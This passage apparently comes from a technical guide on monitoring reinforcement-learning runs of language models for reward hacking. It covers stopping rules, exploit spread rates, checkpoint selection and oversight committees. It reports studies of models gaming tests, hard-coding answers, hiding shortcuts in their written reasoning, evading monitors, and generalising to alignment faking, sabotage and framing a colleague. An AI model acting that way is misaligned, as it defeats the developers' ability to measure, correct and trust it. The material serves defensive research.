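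Miao and colleagues also used the outlier measure for early stopping. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model and monitored the run with InfoRM. On two sets of prompts, the stopped policy had a higher GPT-4 win rate than the policy from the full run, and beat one trained with a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues do not state what value of the measure should end a run, or how often the rule would stop a healthy run. A developer would have to find a threshold from earlier runs.

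An outlier differs from the starting policy's responses, but it isn't necessarily worse. A policy that has learned to solve harder problems might also produce outliers, and a flaw that was already common in the starting policy's responses could spread without producing any. The bottleneck also cannot remove a bias that helps predict the training labels, as length would if annotators consistently preferred padded answers. But policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained on the ordinary reward model, so InfoRM removed at least some length bias.

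The method requires the developer to train InfoRM as well, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representations did not reliably indicate hacking. Miao and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during RL, which improves results. But a policy trained under that penalty will tend to have few outliers whether or not it has found other flaws in the reward model, so a low outlier count is weaker evidence of its quality.

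A more recent signal, from *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), compares how quickly the reward approaches its plateau on training problems and on held-out problems, using curves fitted to each. The signal is the ratio of the held-out rate to the training rate. A ratio near one suggests that both rewards are improving together, and a ratio near zero suggests that the held-out reward has stopped keeping up. In runs with four responses per prompt, two of the three models lagged on held-out problems throughout training, but the two rates were closer with 16 responses per prompt.

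Both rewards come from the same answer check, so the ratio can reveal overfitting but not overoptimization, although the researchers call this lag a sign of reward hacking. The ratio also becomes unreliable late in a run, because the training reward has almost stopped changing, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

### Whether a signal should stop the run

A signal based on the responses and the reward model takes little compute, so a developer can calculate it at every checkpoint. But it cannot replace gold labels. Moya and colleagues proved, for programs that check answers, that the training record alone is not enough to determine whether the accepted answers are right.

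Using the signal to trigger a gold check is safer than letting it stop the run directly. Suppose the signal goes off in 90% of declining runs and 20% of healthy ones. If each alarm leads to a gold comparison on fresh prompts, with a 2.5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the share of healthy runs stopped falls from 20% to 0.5%, while the share of declining runs caught falls from 90% to 81%. Each check costs $3,600, for two grades on each of 900 prompts at $2 per grade, but four out of five healthy runs never need one.

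The calculation assumes at most one alarm per run. If a signal can go off repeatedly, the gold checks need a shared error budget. The developer should also schedule a few gold checks in advance, because the 10% of declining runs that never trigger the signal would otherwise continue to the end. The developer can use a KL budget or a forecast of the peak to time these checks, and can run one early if outliers rise unexpectedly.

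## Sudden and rare failures that an average score misses

A stopping rule based on the average gold reward works best when quality declines slowly and across most responses. It can fail if the policy learns an exploit, a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task, and switches to it between two evaluations. It can also fail if most responses improve while a few become much worse. If 99% of responses improve by 0.05 standard deviations and the other 1% fall by 3, the average still rises by about 0.02, so training would continue even if that 1% deleted users' files.

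### How quickly an exploit can take over

Early evidence of abrupt change comes from small policies acting in simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for tasks such as managing traffic and dosing insulin. With five proxies, true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and with four of the five it fell suddenly. One proxy rewarded a high average speed on a highway. Small networks let a car merge from a ramp, but larger ones kept it waiting so that the other traffic never slowed. Pan and colleagues mostly saw these sudden drops when they made the network larger, not while they trained a single policy.

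Newer studies follow individual runs step by step. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under set rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The share of responses containing it rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. A second experiment used a different prompt and varied the secret word. A word that appeared in 7.8% of responses before training reached half of them after 11 steps. One that started at 1.6% took 18 steps, one at 0.3% took 45, and one at 0.16% had almost reached half by step 100. Rarer exploits took longer to spread, but they still spread.

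Larger models trained on coding and mathematics tasks can change almost as fast. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with incomplete tests. Its gold pass rate, measured on the complete tests, peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of responses that exploited the incomplete tests rose to about 65% over the last 60 steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics run with a planted loophole, in which the proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

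A drop as large as 49% to 12% would be easy to detect with about 30 problems per checkpoint, but it is hard to test the model soon enough.

A check that finds no cheating can also give false reassurance. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the function that tested their code. During the first 10 steps, the models often tried to cheat this way but failed, because their replacement tests included cases that their own solutions could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, so a check at step 20 would have suggested that the cheating had stopped. After that, they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this exploit soon dominated. The pattern appeared in all five repeats with each model, although on easier problems one model kept solving the problems without the exploit.

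Earlier runs only roughly predict the onset of reward hacking, which *SimHack* defines as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit a loophole. Onset differed between repeated runs with the same settings, and a policy that exploited more often before training sometimes reached onset later. The median onset in five real runs differed from the median in another five by an average of 24%. A simulator fitted to runs of a smaller model predicted the median with an average error of 11%.

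Some runs never start cheating. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves number puzzles but can also edit the program that checks its answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when RL began without prior fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a set of examples in which 1.2% showed cheating, several of the others began to cheat within 100 RL steps, and one cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, also reports that RL produced exploits less readily than expected. Most of these studies planted a loophole, and some described it to the model, so they are better evidence of how fast an exploit can spread than of how often one appears in ordinary runs.

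### Whether exploits spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that when models learned to exploit coding tests in the company's RL environments, they also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models pretended to share their developers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims.

Jose and Stastny found a similar effect when they trained Llama 3.3 70B for only 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. In some runs the model learned to exploit the tests, and by the end it did so on nearly every problem. Its scores for misaligned behaviour rose as the exploiting began, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to exploit.

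A replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, had less consistent results. Open models usually learned the exploits, but how far misbehavior spread beyond them depended on the model and the test. In one test, a trading assistant could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. A 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. Its overall misalignment score of 12.8% concealed the one severe result.

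Exploits can also pass from one model to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave other models five test-passing programs from a 14-billion-parameter agent that had learned an exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 then used an exploit in 74% of its own programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.2%.

One confirmed exploit is a reason to test the policy on unrelated tasks too, with varied instructions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 120 fine-tuned models, a learned behaviour tended to spread more widely when the training instructions put the model in a state close to its default.

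### Counting adverse events separately

A clinical trial measures a primary endpoint and records adverse events separately instead of averaging them into the main result. Adverse events are harmful medical events that occur during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Monitors can then stop a trial for harm even when the primary endpoint looks good. A developer can likewise use the gold reward as the primary endpoint and list the failures to count separately, with a definition and a limit for each.

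The definition of an exploit should leave little to judgment. Hu and colleagues count a program as an exploit only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes the ordinary tests, and fails a stricter check on which those tricks don't work. This excludes correct programs that contain suspicious code.

Another approach is to set tasks that a policy cannot pass honestly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any pass counts as an exploit and nobody has to judge the response. The models had already been trained for good character, but they still learned to exploit such tasks during RL.

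### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer checks n independent responses and finds no events. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If each response independently has a small probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n responses is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because ln(0.05) is about −3.0. A developer who sees no failures in n responses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Finding no failures in 300 responses rules out only rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses. At a rate of 0.1%, a million responses would still contain about 1,000 failures.

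The bound assumes that the detector catches every event. If it catches only half, 300 clean responses rule out only rates above 2%. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample and to the checkpoint that answered them. Clean samples of 300 responses from each of five checkpoints limit the average rate across the checkpoints to 0.2%, but the latest checkpoint's rate could still be almost 1%. For all five individual limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 in the bound becomes 4.6.

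If a program can detect the event, the developer can also scan the responses that training already generates. At 256 responses per step, training generates 3,000 in about 12 steps. The detector's verdicts should not affect the reward, because policies may learn to hide exploits from a monitor that affects it, as *SimHack* notes.

### A boundary on event counts

Even an acceptable policy may occasionally invent a reference or refuse a harmless request. The developer can set a tolerable rate for these failures and stop training when the count is too high to be plausibly due to chance at that rate. The table uses a tolerable rate of 1% and 300 fresh responses per look, so a policy that fails at exactly that rate produces three failures per look on average.

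| Look | Responses so far | Stop if this look has at least | Or stop if the total so far is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9 events | 9 events |
| 2 | 600 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 900 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 9 | 23 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 9 | 27 |

If the true failure rate is 1%, each threshold has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. Over five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 1.9% for the separate counts and 1.6% for the running total. Using both raises the limit to about 3.5%.

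The running total is better at detecting a rate that is slightly too high throughout. If the rate is 2% at every look, the running total has about a 73% chance of being over its limit at the fifth look, while the separate counts have a 56% chance of detecting the problem. For a sudden switch, the separate counts are much better. If the first three looks are clean and the rate then jumps to 5%, the fourth look has a 96% chance of reaching nine events, but the running total has only a 3% chance of reaching 23 because the clean looks added no events to it.

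### How far apart the looks can be

In Prime Intellect's experiments, once a word's starting frequency was above about 1%, doubling it saved three to five steps. This suggests that the exploit's odds (the share of responses with the exploit divided by the share without it) doubled about every four steps. The next table assumes 256 responses per step and an exploit that makes up 1% of responses when a check misses it.

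| Steps until the next look | Exploit's share at that look | Exploiting responses generated in between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 70 |
| 20 | 24% | 400 |
| 40 | 91% | 3,600 |

If the example run takes 400 steps and the developer inspects every fourth checkpoint, the inspections are 80 steps apart. The exploit could take over in 40 steps and then shape the policy for another 40 before the next inspection.

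Frequent small samples give more protection than occasional large ones. Increasing a sample from 300 to 3,000 lowers the failure rate it can rule out from 1% to 0.1%, which at this speed gives about 13 more steps of warning. Ten samples of 300, taken eight steps apart, have the same total size and reduce the longest gap between checks from 80 steps to eight. Checking 50 times instead of five raises the threshold for a single check only from 9 events to 11.

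The gap between checks includes the time needed to get results. If human labels take days to arrive, they come too late to catch a change in behavior that takes 20 training steps, unless the run waits for them. Automatic checks are better suited to sudden failures, with people reviewing what the checks flag. If the policy can act on live services, the developer can also limit how many actions it takes before the next check.

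### Events that should pause a run after one occurrence

Severe or hard-to-reverse harm can justify pausing training after a single case, however low the rate. In an early drug trial, one unexpected death that the drug may have caused can halt further dosing until the monitors have reviewed it. The equivalent in training might be a policy that gets out of its isolated test system, sends private data elsewhere or disables the software that monitors it. A developer can judge less serious failures, such as invented references, needless refusals and hard-coded test answers, by their rate.

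A successful attack on the grading program is a borderline case. It may do little harm by itself, but it proves that a loophole exists, and Prime Intellect's results suggest that training can make such attacks more common even when they start out very rare. In a run with thousands of tasks, the developer could suspend the affected task and continue training on the rest.

Rules that pause a run after a single event should cover only a few kinds of event, and a stricter check or a human reader should confirm each flag before the whole run pauses. A 400-step run with 256 responses per step generates about 102,000 responses, so a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses would raise about 100 false alarms. As with any first alarm, access to live services should end immediately, before the flag is confirmed.

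### Failures nobody thought to look for

The main objection to counting events is that developers can define only the failures they expect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the detector searched for three tricks, but some policies also learned to hard-code the expected answers, which it was not designed to detect. Those programs passed the stricter check too.

Reading a random sample of responses can reveal unexpected failures if the failures are common enough. A person who reads 50 responses has a 92% chance of seeing a failure that affects 5% of them, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. Reading the responses with the highest proxy scores should improve the odds, since exploits tend to be among them. Readers should check the answer rather than rely on the policy's written reasoning. In Hu and colleagues' runs, nearly all the exploits by two of the four trained models came with reasoning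 that hid or excused them. Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty could make this worse, because the policy still exploited the tests but wrote as if it were solving the problem.

Anomaly search compares the current policy with an earlier one without specifying in advance what failure to look for. One method, which takes little compute, is to compare word frequencies. When Prime Intellect secretly rewarded "Tuesday" in stories about a forest, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and several other words became more common. But rewarding "copper", which fits such stories naturally, changed almost nothing else. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that measured how far a policy's actions differed from a trusted policy's. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

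The policy's internal activity may be more informative. Wu and Tang found a direction in the model's internal representations by comparing pairs of everyday sentences, only one of which was about taking an illegitimate shortcut. An exploiting coding response scored higher along this direction than an honest one about 97% of the time. The method needed no examples of coding exploits, but someone still had to guess that shortcuts were the relevant concept.

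Targeted probes test for the ability to exploit before the policy uses it often. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and how it might get past them. The answers helped predict later exploiting while its visible rate was still low. But the runs had known loopholes, so the method may work less well when nobody knows what to ask about. Researchers at EleutherAI steer the policy towards known exploits and then estimate how often it would produce them unprompted. Early in training, this method underestimated the true rates by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate would not justify checking less often.

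When one of these searches finds a new type of failure, the developer can define it, add it to the list of events and estimate its rate from a fresh sample.

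## After a stop: which checkpoint to keep and whether to resume

After a run stops, the developer has a series of saved checkpoints, each with a noisy gold score. The checkpoint with the highest score is usually a good policy, but it is rarely as good as its score indicates.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and raters grade 500 responses from each, with no prompt used twice. Each checkpoint's mean score has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations. The highest of the 20 means is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks about 0.08 standard deviations better than it is. If the checkpoints answer the same prompts, and the correlation c between two checkpoints' scores on a prompt is 0.5, the error they share moves all their means equally and doesn't affect which one wins. The winner's apparent lead over the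 average checkpoint then shrinks to about 0.06 standard deviations.

In the example run the checkpoints differ in quality, so luck has less effect on which one scores highest. With 500 labels each, the highest-scoring checkpoint is one of checkpoints 8 to 12 about nine times in ten, and its true quality is on average only about 0.01 below that of the best checkpoint. But its score still overstates its quality by about 0.06. The same is true for a developer who trains to the end and chooses afterwards. The error matters when someone uses the score itself, for example to decide whether the new policy is better than the model already in service.

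Trials that stop early for benefit overstate that benefit in a similar way, because a trial is more likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has favoured the treatment. Suppose the true benefit at an interim analysis is two standard errors and the boundary is three. Only 16% of trials would stop there, with an average estimated benefit of 3.5 standard errors. In a 2010 review, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others. If the full-length trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically find a cut of about 43%.

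When a run is stopped because its measured quality declined, the measured decline is, on average, larger than the true one. With 800 gradings per checkpoint and a threshold of 2.58 standard errors, the runs that stop at checkpoint 15 show an average measured fall of 0.16 from checkpoint 10, although the true fall is 0.11. The stop may still be correct, but the developer should not use that measurement to estimate how much quality the run lost.

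### Correcting the score and the choice

The cleanest correction is to grade the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, as for a reference checkpoint. Grading 900 prompts at $2 each costs $1,800 and gives a standard error of 0.033. If the developer instead regrades several finalists and keeps the one that scores highest, its new score will again be somewhat biased, though less than before.

Shrinkage needs no new labels. It moves a high score back towards the average by an amount that depends on how much of the variation between scores is noise. Gao and colleagues give the formula for selection on a noisy proxy, and the same mathematics applies to checkpoints:

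expected true quality = average + (score − average) × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true quality between checkpoints, and N is the variance of the measurement error. The formula is exact if true quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed. When all the checkpoints are equally good, V is zero and the estimate for the winner equals the average.

The formula works badly if the developer applies it to a whole run. In the example run, the first few checkpoints are so much worse than the rest that V is about 0.032, while N is 0.002, so the formula removes only about 0.01 of the 0.06 overstatement. Averaging the winner's score with those of its two neighbours on each side works better, because true quality changes little near the peak and only about a fifth of the winner's luck remains in the average.

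The developer can also keep the earliest checkpoint that is statistically tied with the best. An earlier checkpoint has had less training against the proxy, so it has had less opportunity to learn flaws that the gold reward misses. The loss from keeping an earlier checkpoint depends on how the developer defines a tie. The table gives approximate results for the example run with 500 labels per checkpoint, where the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.063.

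| Rule | Usual choice | Average loss of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Checkpoints 8 to 12 | 0.01 |
| Earliest within one standard error of the highest | Checkpoints 7 to 9 | 0.02 |
| Earliest within 1.96 standard errors of the highest | Checkpoint 6 or 7 | 0.06 |

The middle rule is a reasonable default. It gives up about 0.01 and typically keeps a policy about 64 nats from the initial policy instead of 100. With fewer labels, more checkpoints look tied and the rule picks an earlier one, so the developer should fix the number of labels before seeing any scores.

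### How reuse wears out a held-out set

Fresh labels are expensive, so developers often reuse one set of prompts for many decisions. How much damage this reuse does depends on whether each result influences what they try next.

Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. If the person learns each score, they can reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answer each question by a majority vote of all 100 sets. The combined answers score about 60% on the held-out set and 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in 2015. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a run after reading its scores does something similar by accident, though much less efficiently.

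Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the developer learns. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The error of the reported best score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The Ladder suits a run that stops by default, where the developer only needs to know whether quality has improved. It is less useful for a run that continues by default, because a plateau and a steep decline produce the same report.

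The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, uses two sets of data. The developer can examine the first freely, but only a program can access the second. When the developer asks for a score, the program compares the results on both sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the result from the first. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the result from the second with random noise added, and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The program also adds noise to the comparison with the threshold, so the developer learns little about any individual prompt in the second set. The added noise is a drawback during training because it makes a decline of 0.1 harder to detect.

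A bound from Daniel Russo and James Zou shows how much precaution a given use of the data needs. If every score has a standard error of s, selection overstates the chosen score on average by at most

s × √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the scores and the choice, which measures how much the choice depends on the scores. For a choice among 20 checkpoints, I is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so with 500 labels per checkpoint the bound is 0.11. The actual figure is 0.08 if the checkpoints are equally good. If the developer uses the results to pick one of 1,000 possible changes to the reward, then scores the new policy on the same prompts, the bound rises to 0.17. Reusing prompts within one run is tolerable if the developer makes only a few decisions from the scores, but it is harder to justify when many runs share the same prompts.

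### Changing the reward after reading the gold results

More information leaks from the gold score into training through what the developer learns from it. Suppose the gold score falls, and the developer reads the graded responses, finds padding, and penalizes length in the next run. The gold score falls again because the policy overuses lists, so the third run penalizes lists too. Each change may be a real improvement, but together they fit the proxy to the flaws the gold raters notice and leave the ones they miss uncorrected.

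New prompts remove luck in the choice of prompts, but they do not solve this problem, because a flaw in the raters or the judge carries over to every prompt. If the gold judge scores confident answers too highly, a developer who revises the proxy reward until this judge approves will probably introduce the same error into the proxy.

The developer therefore needs a second gold measure that never informs a change to the reward. If the ordinary gold reward comes from a language model, domain experts could supply this second measure. They would grade only the final candidate, or one candidate at the end of each major repair. Once the developer revises the reward in response to the experts' grades, those grades become part of the ordinary gold reward, and the developer needs another source for the next final check. A log of every decision that used gold results would show how independent each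 measure still is.

### Whether selection is also optimization

Researchers disagree about how far this concern goes. A stopping criterion is not part of the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. But the developer discards policies that fail the criterion, and this selection is a form of optimization against it.

The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting with a test has a different effect from training against it. In its example, a man looking for a French speaker offers £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a certain phrase in French. If passers-by have no warning, the winner will probably speak French. If a poster around the corner announces the prize and the phrase, the first passer-by looks up the translation and wins, whether or not they speak French. Selection is like the first case, where passing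 remains evidence of the quality the tester cares about. Training against the test is like the second, because it teaches the policy to pass.

The limited effect of selection supports this argument. Choosing one of 20 independently trained policies can make any outcome at most 20 times as likely. If one policy in 1,000 exploits the gold reward, the chance of choosing such a policy is at most 2%. Gradient training has no such limit, as the spread of rare words in Prime Intellect's experiments shows.

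Selection can also achieve too little. The post considers a case where 1% of policies are aligned, meaning they have the aims their developers intended, and aligned policies are twice as likely to pass the test as the others. A policy that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned, and repeating the search until something passes would not improve those odds.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, questions the sharp division between training and validation measures. Almost any training objective has some correlation with alignment, so developers already train on many imperfect proxies for it. It argues that some proxies are more useful for training and others more useful held back, and that holding one back preserves the ability to measure alignment. Another objection is that selection pressure accumulates. A developer who tries hundreds of settings and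 keeps whatever passes is searching for policies that satisfy the test, and may be unable to tell whether the problem is gone or the test has just stopped detecting it.

The first position is more convincing for a single run in which the gold reward is checked only a few times. Stopping on the gold reward then applies very little selection pressure. There is a much greater danger that the proxy shares the gold reward's flaws, because gradient training would then exploit those flaws without ever using a gold label. Over a long programme of runs, the first position becomes less convincing, because every setting kept from earlier runs carries forward some of the selection that produced it.

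### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported a case in which training did act directly on a signal that monitors rely on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

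Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

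A developer who judged that run by the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. The result shows how quickly a useful signal can degrade once it enters the reward, and Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Because the result concerns gradient pressure, it does not show that reading the reasoning to decide when to stop would have the same effect.

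Leaving a signal out of the reward does not fully protect it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories against a reward model that scored only the finished story. The share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from still rose from 1% to 59%. The model writes each story as a continuation of its reasoning, so training that reinforces habits in one can spread them to the other.

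### Retraining the reward model and continuing

A developer who stops near the peak can correct the proxy and train further. Gao and colleagues used their RL law to predict the benefit of doing this repeatedly. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the developer trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

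R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The predicted benefit over a single round is therefore βd ln k. In the example run, with β = 0.1, two rounds of distance 10 would gain 2.0 in total, compared with 0.61 for one round of distance 20.

This prediction is probably too optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so the last round has as much room for improvement as the first. It also assumes that the distances add up, as they would if every round pushed the policy in much the same direction. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they note that it can hold only up to some number of rounds because the RL law fails at very short distances.

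In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the procedure for four rounds. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, although here a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels.) In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

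The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy kept positive gold scores at similar distances, though some overoptimization remained.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the proxy trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first round's proxy, so it helps to collect comparisons on responses like those the policy now writes.

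Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because the policy overoptimized again in the second round and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement on average but did not recover the most badly overoptimized runs. This method did better with a proxy of 160 million parameters.

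These results do not settle what a developer with a stopping rule should do. Wolf and colleagues continued training from the end of each round, after the damage, whereas a stopping rule would let the developer continue from a checkpoint near the peak. Wolf and colleagues describe early stopping as important for anyone who does not return to the original policy, but they did not test it. Returning to the original policy is also expensive. In the example run, reaching checkpoint 10 again would cost $50,000, but a developer who stopped at checkpoint 15 has only $25,000 of the $100,000 budget left.

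### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues repair the reward without stopping. In their method, Dynalize, the reward model remains in place and a language model adds penalties for specific habits:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the responses that training is about to reinforce.
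2. It may propose one new penalty, with a written description of the habit, if at least two different prompts provide evidence of it.
3. A smaller model checks every training response against the list of active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
4. The method removes a penalty when no response in a sample matches it any longer.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing stories. They used outside benchmarks as the gold reward. The late average in the table covers checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

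| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best checkpoint | Reward model alone, late average | Dynalize, best checkpoint | Dynalize, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize's late average with penalties beat the best checkpoint without them by 0.15 on counselling and 1.9 on stories. That checkpoint is what perfect early stopping would have achieved, and selection bias inflates its score. Repairing the reward therefore gave better policies than stopping at the right moment could have.

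The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could favour Dynalize. But with a different judge, Kimi K3, the late averages were 4.05 with Dynalize and 3.59 without it, a similar gap.

The list of penalties is also a record of what the policy had learned. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end. With Dynalize, "Okay" also spread at first, then declined after a penalty for it entered the list. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. Once a habit is penalized, a low count of it is weaker evidence of quality, as with Miao and colleagues' outlier penalty.

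Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model permanently. They used the habits they had found to build about 15,000 new comparisons, added them to the original 30,000 and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy learned mostly different habits. Retraining helped more in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, perhaps because they collected new judgments on whatever the latest policy wrote, while Baldo and colleagues' new comparisons covered faults they had already found. The tasks and model sizes also differed.

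### When to repair and when to stop for good

A repair is most likely to work when the developer can name the fault. If the policy pads its answers or opens most of them with the same word, a penalty is easy to add and should take effect within a few dozen steps. If raters prefer the older checkpoint but nobody can say why, it is better to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, because annotators can recognize a worse answer without explaining what is wrong with it. At $2 each, 1,000 comparisons cost $2,000, far less than the remaining training.

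Stopping for good makes more sense when little improvement was left, or when each repair has led to a new exploit of similar severity. It is also safer when the developer suspects that the gold reward itself is faulty, since a repair would then train the policy towards a faulty standard.

The developer can test a repair before paying for all of it. In the example run, the developer would return to checkpoint 10, train for two more checkpoints with the repaired reward, and compare the result with checkpoint 10. Detecting a gain of 0.10 with 90% power takes about 1,050 prompts, which costs $4,200 for both policies. Because the run has already failed once, it should now continue only if this comparison shows an improvement.

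The comparison needs new grades for checkpoint 10 as well. If the developer reused its winning score from the first selection, an equally good resumed policy would appear about 0.06 worse. With 500 labels per score, a test designed for a 2.5% false-alarm rate would then have a rate of roughly 12%.

The error budget for a resumed run depends on what changed. If fresh labels fail to confirm the decline and the developer resumes the same run with the same reward, the remaining looks should share the unused part of the original budget. For example, if the schedule allowed 0.5% at each of five looks and the alarm came at the third, 1.0% is left for the last two.

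Training resumed with a repaired reward is a new run, so it can reasonably have its own 2.5% limit on the chance of a false alarm. The developer also needs to limit the opposite error, in which a useless repair passes its first comparison by luck. The chance of this error grows with each attempted repair, just as the chance of a false alarm grows with each look. Allowing a 1.25% chance for the first repair, 0.63% for the second, 0.31% for the third and so on, halving each time, keeps the total below 2.5% however many repairs the developer tries. The first three thresholds are then 2.24, 2.50 and 2.73 standard errors. Whoever approves the resumption should see the number of earlier attempts along with the latest result.

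## Who should have the authority to stop a run

The people closest to a training run usually want it to succeed, so they may be reluctant to stop it when it crosses its stopping boundary. Medical researchers faced the same problem in the 1960s. In 1967, outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended that a formal committee review each large trial's results as they accumulated, because the people who designed and ran the trial could not be fully objective about them. Such groups are now called data monitoring committees.

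### How a data monitoring committee works

The FDA's 2024 draft guidance describes current practice, but in July 2026 the FDA still listed it as not in effect. The latest final guidance dates from March 2006. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the agency strongly recommends one whenever participants risk serious illness or death.

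The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members. Most are clinicians or specialists in running trials, and one should be a statistician. Apart from their pay for committee work, members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. People known for strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable.

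The committee works under a written charter that sets out the questions it will address, when it will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the results.

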